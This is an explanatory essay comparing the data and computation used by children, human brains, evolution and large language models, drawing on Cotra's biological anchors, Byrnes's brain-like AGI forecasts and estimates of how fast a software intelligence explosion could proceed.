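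Kim and colleagues also report a 17.5-fold gain on mathematics. They took an existing model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model that other researchers had trained on all 73 billion tokens. This comparison favors the ensemble, because the 73-billion-token model used the original settings. Reducing the batch size alone (the number of examples processed before each update) raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and might have helped the larger run too.

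### Dividing up the gap

A five-year-old has heard 60 million words and a model is trained on 36 trillion tokens, a ratio of 600,000. Bracket training reduces the data a network needs by a factor of about 1.5, and regularised ensembles reduce it by a factor of 3.75, or perhaps 5.17. Nobody has combined the two, but if the gains multiplied, they would reduce the data needed by a factor of between 6 and 8. That would close less than one of the nearly six orders of magnitude between child and model, leaving a ratio of 75,000 or more.

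Most of the gap that researchers can explain comes from training recipes that companies tuned to save compute. This supports the claim that current training wastes data and that some of the waste is avoidable. But Kim and colleagues' web-text experiments, which gave the factors of 3.75 and 5.17, used only networks that started from random weights, so a lack of inherited knowledge of language didn't cause this waste.

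The line between recipes and priors isn't sharp, however. Weight decay is a prior, a mild preference for small weights, and it acts throughout training, as Well and colleagues say a real prior should. It isn't specific to language, but in these experiments it helped more than training on brackets. A stronger and more specific preference that also lasted throughout training might do better than either.

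The factor of 1.5 is a lower limit on how much missing priors contribute. It measures the gain from the priors researchers have managed to put into a network, which were a crude guess at what might be useful. McCoy and Griffiths' tenfold gain on formal languages shows how much a prior can save when it fits the task, but even a tenfold gain on English would remove only one order of magnitude from the gap between children and language models.

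Some of the unexplained remainder also comes from training models on knowledge that a child doesn't have, so it isn't all inefficiency. A hundred million words can be enough for the grammar tests in BabyLM, which leaves hardly any gap for priors to close. The gap may be very large for conversation and reasoning, but we don't know how many of the 36 trillion tokens a model would need to match a five-year-old, because nobody trains a model to know only what a five-year-old knows.

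It would take a different experiment to separate what children inherit from what they learn by looking, touching and talking. McCoy and Griffiths suggest using their method to give each of several networks a different theory's account of what children inherit, then training them all on the language that children receive to see which one learns most like a child. The largest collection of transcribed conversations with children is too small to train a large language model, as Frank points out, and collections that include video are even smaller.

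## Counting a brain's computation: one lifetime or all of evolution

Children learn from fewer words than language models do, but a child's brain is also seeing, moving and planning. Researchers can estimate how much computation all this takes in FLOP and compare it with a training run. The result depends almost entirely on whether they count one lifetime or all of evolution. A large recent model took hundreds of times as much computation to train as a brain does in growing up, but only a minute fraction of what animal nervous systems did while the human brain was evolving.

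Both biological figures come from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report she wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. "TAI" is transformative AI, which would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wanted to know how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when a company could afford it. Nobody could measure the required compute directly, so she used several biological quantities as reference points, or anchors.

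### The lifetime anchor

The smaller figure is the computation one brain does from birth to about 32, the age at which Cotra assumes an intelligent person reaches peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The first number is roughly the median estimate in a report on the brain by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. Brains don't perform floating-point operations, so Carlsmith estimates how many a computer would need to do the same work. Cotra uses his figures of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, each passing on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second. That gives 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. The total in FLOP depends on how many operations it takes to imitate one signal, so 10¹⁵ could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

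The number of years counted matters much less. Byrnes thinks 30 is more than necessary, since the best 15-year-old programmers are better than most adults, but counting only 15 would just halve the total.

### The evolution anchor

The larger figure covers all animal nervous systems since neurons first appeared:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Neurons probably appeared about 600 million years ago, which is 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, and Cotra rounds this to 10¹⁶. The other two numbers are for nematodes, small worms that include *C. elegans*. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive at any time. Cotra assigns each one 10,000 FLOP per second, because *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses. Today's seven billion people together do about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, nearly as much as the worms' 10²⁵. But for almost all of evolutionary history there were few people or none,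 so she treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode.

The weakest assumption is that all this computation was needed to produce a human brain. If the seas and soils had held ten times as many worms, the anchor would be ten times as high, although the human brain might have been no harder to evolve. Cotra recognises that populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, because their size depends on how many animals a habitat can support. Luck also played a large part in which animals survived, and engineers could design more reliable tests.

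Other omissions make the figure too low. Evolution took place in physical bodies on a real planet, whereas a simulation would also have to compute at least some of those surroundings. The anchor also leaves out evolution before neurons existed. Cotra spent less time on this anchor than on the others and made no correction in either direction, which she calls partly an "easy fudge".

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2024 draft, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to set an upper limit on the figure by estimating how much computation the solar energy reaching Earth could power. An earlier estimate had assumed the lowest energy use that physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt instead assumed the efficiency of a human brain, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or of a whole human body, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Both limits are slightly below Cotra's estimate, and both are very uncertain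 because they depend on how much of the energy is assumed to have reached nervous systems.

### A training run beside both

Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The table compares it with both anchors and two earlier systems: AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, and Google's language model PaLM.

| What is counted | FLOP | Multiple of one lifetime |
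|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | 10²³ | 0.1 |
| One human brain, from birth to 32 | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| Animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁷ |

Training Grok 4 used 500 times as much computation as one lifetime, but the evolution anchor is 200 trillion times larger than that training run. At Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ FLOP per second, the run equals 50 seconds of evolution. Later models may have used more, but even a run ten times as large would be more than 13 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

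Both ratios compare learners with different abilities. Language models acquire knowledge that no single brain has, which accounts for some of the 500-fold difference, as it does for some of the extra text they read.

### How much worse than a brain to assume software is

Cotra didn't expect 10²⁴ FLOP to be enough for a transformative model. Even assuming the lifetime anchor was the right one, she multiplied this figure by about 1,000, a factor she calls somewhat arbitrary. One reason was that AI systems already needed far more experience than people. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar had 10,000 lifetimes of experience. She also cites a comparison of human technology with natural equivalents, in which the human version typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Babies may also be born with priors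 about faces, objects or language that a network would have to learn.

Cotra then largely ruled out amounts of compute that companies could already afford, since nobody had produced a transformative model with them. According to Epoch AI, this left a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP for the lifetime anchor. She gave that anchor a weight of only 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. She gave most of the weight to estimates between the two, which are based on the brain's FLOP per second and the amount of data a network of that size would need.

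In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Byrnes objects to the factor of 1,000. He says converting a brain's activity into FLOP already allows for computers being worse at what the brain does. Simulating a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would use 200 kilowatts on hardware that does 5 billion operations per joule, while a brain uses about 20 watts. The simulation is already 10,000 times less energy-efficient than the brain, so another factor of 1,000 would count the same disadvantage twice.

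Byrnes thinks the right factor may even be well below 1. Some circuits of perhaps 30 neurons just produce a steady rhythm. A computer could produce the same rhythm with one line of code, *y* = sin(*ωt* + *φ*), which takes much less calculation than simulating all 30 neurons. If engineers understood the brain's learning algorithm, they could take many such shortcuts, which is why he expects brain-like training to need little computation.

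Byrnes's argument applies only to a machine that learns the way a brain does. He assumes for the sake of argument that the brain's algorithm is fundamentally different from deep learning and that people will come to understand it. The networks companies actually train have been observed to need a large amount of experience, so it is reasonable for Cotra to allow for it.

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whom the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422* (2026), criticises Cotra's allowance on different grounds. He says she based it on comparisons, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, most of which have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. He puts her allowance at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, although her discussion of the anchors uses a factor of about 10 for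 running a model and about 1,000 for the lifetime anchor. Still, his criticism applies to the part of the 1,000 that comes from manufacturing costs, because an estimate of what "2020 algorithms" need should change as algorithms improve, and comparisons like the one with kidneys don't reflect that improvement. The figures for GPT-3 and AlphaStar, by contrast, describe machine learning at that time.

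### Whether training replaces a childhood or evolution

If pre-training does the job of a childhood, 500 lifetimes looks very inefficient. If it does evolution's job as well, it looks extraordinarily cheap.

Zador's name for supervised learning in artificial neural networks, "supervised evolution", implies that we should count both an animal's lifetime and its evolution. He reasons that most of the data that make an animal successful reach it through its genome rather than its own experience. He describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring.

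Karpathy's description of pre-training as "crappy evolution" supports the same conclusion, but only for the problem-solving circuits, which may correspond to something people inherit. Pre-training also supplies knowledge, most of which people have to learn, such as chemistry. It is therefore comparable partly to evolution and partly to schooling, and nobody has measured how much of the compute goes to each.

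Even if pre-training did only evolution's work, 10⁴¹ FLOP would be a poor standard of efficiency. The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains why natural selection wasted so much:

1. A generation of animals is born and learns throughout life.
2. The animals die, and everything they learned is lost.
3. Some had more offspring than others, so the mix of genes changes slightly.

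By Pope's conservative estimate, a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Evolution takes one step in that time, and none of what the brain learned is inherited genetically. Humans partly escaped this limit when they began to pass on knowledge through culture. Pope calculates that if a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

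Natural selection was so wasteful that almost any method looks efficient by comparison, judging by the limits on genetic information in the work of Worden and of Hledík and colleagues. If it contributed at most 10 million bits to the brain's design, as Worden estimates, it used at least 10³⁴ FLOP per bit, equivalent to 20 million Grok 4 training runs. With the 600 million bits in Hledík and colleagues' example, the figure is still more than 300,000 runs per bit. All these numbers are rough.

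Pope argues mainly against the "sharp left turn", a predicted leap in AI capabilities that would resemble humanity's rapid rise. He argues that the human leap happened because culture began to preserve learning that had previously been lost. AI developers don't run billions of steps of learning and then delete the result, so he sees no similar billionfold gain available to them. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses so much more compute than the last one that reusing the old model's training would save comparatively little.

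AI systems do lose one kind of learning, the kind that happens within a session. A model that works out the rules of a new game from its prompt loses them when the session ends, unless someone saves its notes or uses the record in later training. Recovering that learning could be valuable, but a gain of anything like a factor of a billion seems unlikely.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares the genome to the program that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and the adult to the trained model. On this view, the engineers play the role of evolution, so a training run's computation should be compared with that of one lifetime.

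He gives two main reasons for thinking that people will design an AGI's learning algorithm themselves. First, engineers have usually borrowed ideas from nature without repeating evolution. The Wright brothers, for example, studied soaring birds but designed their own aeroplane. Second, automated search is best at producing things that take little computation to run and are too complicated to design by hand, such as an image classifier. Learning algorithms, by contrast, take a lot of computation to run and work on fairly simple principles.

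Later evidence has weakened Byrnes's case. He wrote that people had invented every learning algorithm anyone had heard of, but Oh and colleagues then used a search to find one that beat the human designs on Atari games. Astra's ability to learn a new game within its prompt also emerged during training, without engineers programming it. Training can evidently produce a fast learner as well as a store of knowledge, which makes it resemble evolution.

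The lifetime figure is still the fairer comparison for a single training run. It estimates how much computation a learner uses once its design exists, and engineers design the network and its learning rule before the run starts. The evolution figure estimates how much computation it took to find the learner's design. It should be compared with the whole history of AI research, including failed experiments, and even a million runs the size of Grok 4 would total only 5 × 10³² FLOP. But the 500-fold ratio overstates the waste to the extent that a training run also builds general abilities that a baby has from birth.

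### Fields too new for evolution

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2025 that inherited knowledge can't fully explain why people learn so efficiently. Evolution had a long time to prepare animals for seeing and moving. But people also quickly learn subjects such as mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people have a better method of learning.

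If he is right, engineers may not need most of evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP. A learning rule can be short enough to fit in a genome, and engineers can use one without repeating the search that found it.

But a new field doesn't necessarily require new abilities. Programming draws on language and planning, and geometry draws on a sense of space. Video games are as recent as programming, yet the players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment relied heavily on what they knew from everyday life. Artificial networks also reuse abilities, as Hu and colleagues found with brackets and English.

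Reuse doesn't seem to explain everything, though. In Dubey and colleagues' study, it left much of the gap between people and the program unexplained, and the Go programs' trouble with circular groups also looks like a weakness in learning. These results are consistent with the better method Sutskever has in mind, but they don't separate its effect from that of the decades of other experience the adults in both cases had.

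People may also learn mathematics less quickly than it seems. Most spend ten years or more on it at school, with teachers and textbooks that present the results of centuries of work. A fairer test would give people a task with as little as possible in common with ordinary life. The video game with every visual clue hidden came close, and people struggled with it. Whatever their general method of learning is, it was much less effective without familiar things to work on.

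### One yardstick for brains and networks

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell goes further than Byrnes in leaving evolution out. In 2022 he proposed that the performance of the best brains and networks depends mainly on one quantity:

*P* = *C* × *T*

Here *C* is how much computation the system does per unit of time, *T* is how long it trains, and *P* is the total computation over that training. Cannell calculated *P* for animals, parts of brains and AI systems, and compared the totals with a rough ranking of their abilities.

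| System | Total training computation |
|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 10¹¹ |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Language areas of the human brain | 10²⁴ |
| Whole human brain | 10²⁵ |

Cannell's figure for the human brain is ten times Cotra's, so Grok 4 would have used 50 times as much computation as a person, rather than the 500 times implied by Cotra's figure. He argues that evolution's contribution matters in the smallest brains, but in larger ones learning during life greatly outweighs what a small genome can pass on. Human culture also adds the compressed experience of earlier generations.

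This directly challenges the claim that learning from scratch wastes compute. If similar totals of compute produce similar abilities, networks are already about as compute-efficient as brains, however much data they need. In the table, the totals for GPT-3 and the language areas of a human brain are within a factor of about three of each other.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The ordering of the animals is easy to accept, but there is no common test for comparing the abilities of a honey bee that flies home across fields with those of a program that labels photographs. Cannell placed the two kinds of system on one scale largely by judgement. Performance can also change a great deal while total computation stays the same. KataGo, for instance, matched an earlier Go program with a fiftieth of its compute. A fiftyfold difference is small on a scale that covers 14 orders of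 magnitude, but it would matter a lot to a company paying for a training run.

Cannell argues that computation limits ability but doesn't guarantee it. His list includes the computers that ran the Ethereum cryptocurrency, which did 5 × 10²⁸ operations without learning anything. He gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032 and said it might need new algorithms. That makes the model hard to refute, because a network that exceeds the human total but lacks some human ability may not have the right algorithm yet. It also means we can't use the model to estimate how much computation a better algorithm would save.

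### The forecast six years later

Cotra's report put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander says that this no longer looks plausible, although much of her reasoning has held up. She was close on how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast computing would get cheaper. He attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, which Cotra assumed would make algorithms about 30% more efficient each year. Data from Epoch AI suggest that the yearly gain is 200%, a threefold improvement.

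Her estimate relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be even slower. Alexander says later research found that measured progress depends heavily on the task. Researchers had already made the obvious improvements at AlexNet's level, which was an easy target, but had much more to gain at the frontier.

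Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute, which counts both added computing power and better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. The newer data imply 10.7-fold growth a year. An increase of 12 orders of magnitude, roughly what Alexander has in mind, would take about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

The faster rate is also evidence that training methods in 2020 were very inefficient. If algorithms improve threefold every year, then after five years a company needs about 1/240 as much compute for the same result. Researchers removed much of the inefficiency through many improvements over several years, as with KataGo, without copying a brain or repeating evolution.

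Grok 4 provides a rough test of the lifetime anchor. Algorithms improved between 2020 and 2025, so matching its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training with 2020 algorithms would take about 10²⁹ FLOP. That is above the median of 10²⁸ FLOP that Cotra derived from the lifetime anchor, yet Grok 4 has not had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her distribution was wide, so this doesn't refute the anchor, but it is evidence against the idea that networks of the current kind need only modestly more computation than a human lifetime. It isn't evidence against Byrnes's version, because he assumes an algorithm nobody has yet found.

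Alexander thinks that the dispute over the anchors themselves made little difference to the forecast. The highest and lowest ones roughly cancel, and using only a middle one, a human-sized brain that can plan over hours or days, barely changes the result. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's own report has 10⁴¹.)

A critical reply to Alexander's essay rejects this defence. Averaging several guesses helps if each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but the evolution anchor counts mostly computation by worms, which has no clear connection to the difficulty of building an AGI. If Cotra's method can produce an estimate like that, the reply argues, there is little reason to trust its middle estimates. The criticism is fair, because getting an average near a plausible value doesn't show that the anchors measured anything. Alexander himself allows that the result may have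 been luck.

The reply also disagrees with Alexander about whether AI has had the kind of paradigm shift predicted by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and one of Cotra's earliest critics. Since 2024, companies have improved models by letting them reason for longer before they answer. The reply counts this as such a shift because it changed how capability grows with compute. Alexander considers it only a kink in the trend, too small to explain the forecast's error.

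Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* describes Yudkowsky's view that the right comparison for training lies somewhere between evolution, where blind chance eventually finds something good, and childhood, where an intelligent learner gets as much as it can from its experience. Yudkowsky expects new paradigms to move training towards the childhood end and make it more efficient. But even one human lifetime isn't a firm lower limit on training compute, because the 10²⁴ FLOP estimate is for imitating a brain, and a computer might learn the same things with less.

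## How large a jump the gap could allow

If a computer can learn what a person learns with less calculation than a brain does, the hardware for human-level AI already exists and only the algorithm is missing. Steve Byrnes believes this is the case. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that an AI as capable as a person, thinking at a person's speed, would need about one gaming graphics card, and that the same card could train it. He expects training to take 1,000 times less compute than companies were using for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his estimate comes to about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of Cotra's estimate for one human lifetime.

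Byrnes's learner would start from random weights. He thinks current methods lack the brain's learning algorithm rather than its inherited knowledge, so he keeps the last premise of the argument against scaling in his forecast but drops much of the first.

Byrnes also expects very little warning. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he thinks it will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that reasons much better and faster than people in nearly every field. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, estimates millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes expects this step to take at most two years, and he doesn't rule out a single training run going from unimpressive to superintelligent within a week.

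Byrnes argues that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text. Imitation makes a system useful early, but it offers no obvious way to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like learner has to build its own understanding, so it would look unimpressive for a long time. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would let such a system become useful but stop it before superintelligence. He compares the system to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and little more to surpass every human.

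The compute estimate has less support. Byrnes bases it on his opinions about which calculations the brain is doing, and he says he won't defend it in the essay. He doesn't know when someone will find the algorithm, but he tends to say "probably 5 to 25 years".

### Byrnes's earlier and later views

His 2021 estimate was more cautious. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* concludes that once people understand the brain's learning algorithm, training would plausibly (with a probability above about 25%) cost less than $10 million, roughly the price of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2019. Prices have fallen a lot since then. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put 3 × 10²³ FLOP at about $200,000. At that rate, a whole lifetime's worth, 10²⁴ FLOP, would cost about $670,000.

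The 2021 essay allowed up to ten years between understanding the algorithm and using it on an industrial scale, because engineers would have to rebuild some of their software and chips. By 2025, he had come to expect engineers to do most of that work while the method still looked irrelevant.

In February 2026, Byrnes told Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he should not have said language models would plateau, since even chess programs keep getting better at chess. He supposed that what coding agents could do by then would have surprised his earlier self. But he still thinks language models have permanent weaknesses, which show up more the further a task is from anything in their training data. GPT-6 Astra's scores on unfamiliar games, published seven months later, are some evidence against this view. The games are short, however, and Byrnes is mainly concerned with projects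 such as founding a company and running it for years.

### What existing chips could do

An H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second at its peak. Suppose a company has 200,000 of them and gets 40% of the peak in practice:

200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁹) = 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours

So if an algorithm as compute-efficient as a brain existed, this company could do a lifetime of learning in an afternoon. With Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP, it would take about four minutes. In 100 days the same chips could do about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for roughly 700 lifetimes or 35,000 of Byrnes's training runs. The company could also use all that compute to train one learner far larger than a brain.

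This is the compute overhang in its most dramatic form, and the calculation leaves out nearly everything that could slow it down.

This calculation assumes the chips could do all the learning at once, but what a child can learn depends on what it has already learned. Fitting 10⁹ seconds of life into 12,500 seconds would mean living 80,000 times faster than a person. In 2021, Byrnes used the pace of AlphaStar's training to estimate that it would take 140 days, about 80 times faster than life. Chips also lose time sending signals to one another. By one measure of communication, the supercomputers of 2015 couldn't quite keep up with a brain in real time. Byrnes replies that most connections in a brain are short, so most signals would stay within one chip, and he estimates that this cuts the traffic between chips about a thousandfold. Having many copies of the system go through different experiences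 and pool what they learn might also save time, but nobody knows whether an undiscovered algorithm would allow that.

Memory is a smaller problem for the company than for someone with a gaming card. A brain-like learner that stored one 16-bit number for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would need 200 terabytes. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes, so 2,500 of them could hold that much. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes is more than 6,000 times too small, so Byrnes's forecast holds only if the algorithm stores far less than one number per synapse.

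His figures for speed are not quite consistent either. At a sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a reasonable guess for a good gaming card, 2 × 10²² FLOP would take over six years. He says training on one card might take "many months", and that researchers would more likely use ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. At 40% of peak, ten H100s would need about 58 days. These mismatches are small compared with the uncertainty in the whole forecast, but training on one graphics card in the time he suggests would require even less computation than his thousandfold reduction leaves. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* similarly says that a gaming card might take years or decades to train an adult-level AGI.

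The calculation also covers only the successful run, not the failed ones before it. Byrnes expects researchers to need only one or two full-length runs, plus many small experiments. He bases this on GPT-3, whose settings OpenAI chose from smaller tests before training the full model once, but OpenAI already had an algorithm that worked.

If training takes so little compute, the algorithm should also be easier to find. Thousands of people could have stumbled on an early version by now, and nobody has. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have built them years earlier, though he lists exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, has had a million-dollar prize on it for years, and a proof might still turn out to be short. These examples show that a simple idea can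 stay undiscovered for a long time, but they don't make it likely that this algorithm exists.

### What a better learner could get from old text

We can do the same kind of calculation for data, but we can infer little from it about what a machine could do. Qwen3's training text is about 90,000 times what a keen reader has heard and read by the age of 20. That ratio is correct, but it doesn't imply that a machine that learned from text as efficiently as a person could acquire the learning of 90,000 people.

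Much of the text repeats the same information, so 90,000 times as much text doesn't contain 90,000 times as much knowledge. Current models have also already learned the common facts well. A better learner would probably gain most where there is little text, such as in a technical field with one good textbook, because a current model may need many more examples than the field has produced.

A scaling law gives a slightly better idea of the size of the gain. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the part of the loss that more text could remove shrank roughly in proportion to the amount of text raised to the power −0.235. A learner that got 1,000 times as much from each token would reduce that part to about a fifth:

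1,000^(−0.235) ≈ 0.2

The rest of the loss wouldn't change. This assumes that the same formula holds over a far wider range than anyone has tested, and that the new learner would follow it. Nobody has a formula for predicting abilities from the lower loss either, so the gain might be anything from somewhat better prose to expert judgement in hundreds of fields.

The word ratio may also measure the wrong thing. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that everything a child senses, counted as tokens, plausibly matches or exceeds a language model's training data.

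Byrnes disagrees in the comments. He thinks more than 99% of the information reaching the brain is visual, yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else except where sight matters, and he says the same of deafblind people. If human intelligence depended on all that visual data, losing it should do much more damage. This is a strong argument against the claim that the volume of sensory data closes the gap, though the senses may still help with meaning.

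They also disagree about whether imagination counts as extra practice. EfficientZero and similar programs learn from little real experience partly by planning inside a learned model. One could argue that people do the same, so their real experience understates how much they practice. Byrnes answers that someone playing chess in their head isn't paying attention to much else, so replaying the past takes the place of new experience.

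His own test would give a general learning algorithm the same amount of data as a human learner, the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds followed by 30 hours in a real car, and see whether it can drive. He says no existing algorithm can do this, since the companies building self-driving cars would otherwise have taken such an easy route. The post's author gives a 60% chance that a much larger system related to EfficientZero could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but it would need over 1,000 times as much memory as the computer in a Tesla has. Like Kim and colleagues' ensembles, it would need less data but more hardware, and the post's author expects the same of most ways of closing the gap.

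*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, on Gwern's website, proposes saving both data and compute by training networks with far more weights than usual on small, varied and heavily filtered datasets, using very large steps. These steps would move the network out of mediocre solutions and into one that generalises as people do. If this worked, it would produce the efficient kind of learner the jump requires, and it would still be deep learning. The proposal is still speculation, and there is little sign that the best companies have found anything similar. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, thinks it is unclear whether training has become much more data-efficient in the last few years, and attributes most of the improvement to wider and better data.

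### Replies to Byrnes

In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he expects a slower change even if a new kind of AI replaces language models. He argues that a weak and inefficient version of the new method would come first, and that companies would run it on their largest clusters and combine it with language models. He expects someone to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, using a much bigger machine, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. That would give the world a warning and spread the jump over the time it takes to make the method efficient.

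Greenblatt doesn't think a simple core implies a short development time. Someone could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, yet getting from that core to present systems took years of work. He also thinks engineers could add imitation to a brain-like learner, even though brains do little of it, and so get useful results earlier.

Byrnes doubts the last point. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. Byrnes thinks a module that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would get in the way of her learning. Greenblatt answers that engineers only need some way to use human data, and it needn't be that one.

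They also interpret AlphaZero differently. Greenblatt roughly estimates that each tenfold increase in AlphaZero's compute raised its play by 2 to 4 standard deviations, measured against the spread of human players. (A standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and about one person in 40 is more than two above average.) Going from a skilled amateur to far above the best human would then take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase once systems match the best people.

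His figures make a large difference to the overhang. Suppose 10²⁴ FLOP produced a system as able as a skilled human, two standard deviations above average, and strongly superhuman ability were 7.5 standard deviations above average.

| Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Extra compute needed | Time on 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's range for AlphaZero | 30 to 300 times | 4 to 43 days |
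| 1.2 standard deviations | about 38,000 times | about 15 years |

If the first line holds, the company's AI goes from human level to far beyond it within weeks, on the same chips and with the same algorithm. If the second holds, the jump stalls near the top of the human range, and going further takes better algorithms or many more chips. The method doesn't exist yet, so nobody knows which line would apply to it.

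Another commenter argues that because natural selection improves a design in small steps, each useful by itself, the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of innovations. The genome certainly has room for 20. If there are that many, researchers might find a few, build a weak AGI and then need years to find the rest.

But people who copy a machine needn't follow the order in which it developed. A reply compares the brain to a steam engine, which engineers improved step by step. Someone who copies a modern engine part by part may have nothing that works until the last part is in place. Byrnes makes the related point that a partial brain-like system may work but won't impress anyone until it does something language models can't. Better language models therefore make his scenario more sudden, because a new system has to do more before people notice it. They also make it less important, because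 they already provide many of the abilities the new system would bring.

### How much efficiency remains

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, describes a different route to a jump, in which AI systems take over all AI research at one company and keep improving the software (here, both algorithms and data) while the amount of hardware stays fixed. This route doesn't involve a single missing algorithm. How far it can go depends on how much better software can get.

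Davidson and Houlden estimate the size of the jump in two stages. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research takes about 10²⁸ FLOP to train. Human learning takes about 10²⁴, so training could become 4 orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched that, or 2 to 6 allowing for uncertainty. They then list ways a learner could improve on human learning.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Possible gain |
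|---|---|
| Training on far more data than a life contains | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical limits, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of what makes some people cleverer than others | 3 to 10 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination among copies | 3 to 10 |

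Multiplying the low figures together gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was too high because they suspected some double counting, so they cut it to 10. Adding the first stage brings the total to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They are estimating how far capability could rise with a fixed amount of compute, so the range doesn't imply that anyone could train a human-level system with 10¹⁶ times less compute.

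Davidson and Houlden say that much of this is guesswork, and the largest item is especially doubtful. It comes from applying a rule for language models, about 20 tokens of training data for each weight, to the brain. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, but at one data point per second it receives only 10⁹ data points in 30 years, far too few for its size by this rule. Davidson and Houlden admit that the brain may follow a completely different rule. Without this item, the second stage would range from about 3 to 9 orders of magnitude before any trimming.

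The speed of progress depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. In their model, *r* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling takes longer or shorter than the one before according to

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

where *p* measures how much extra researchers working in parallel speed things up. With their median values, *r* = 1.2 and *p* = 0.3, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. With *r* = 0.6, each takes about 15% longer. In the full model, *r* falls towards zero as software nears its limit, so every explosion eventually slows down.

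By their measure, software has recently doubled about every three months. They guess that automating research would make progress 8 times faster at first, so a doubling would take about 11 days. They credit software with half of recent AI progress, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress, or 24 doublings, which would take about nine months at 11 days each. Across the whole range of their guesses, they give about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress fits into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years does.

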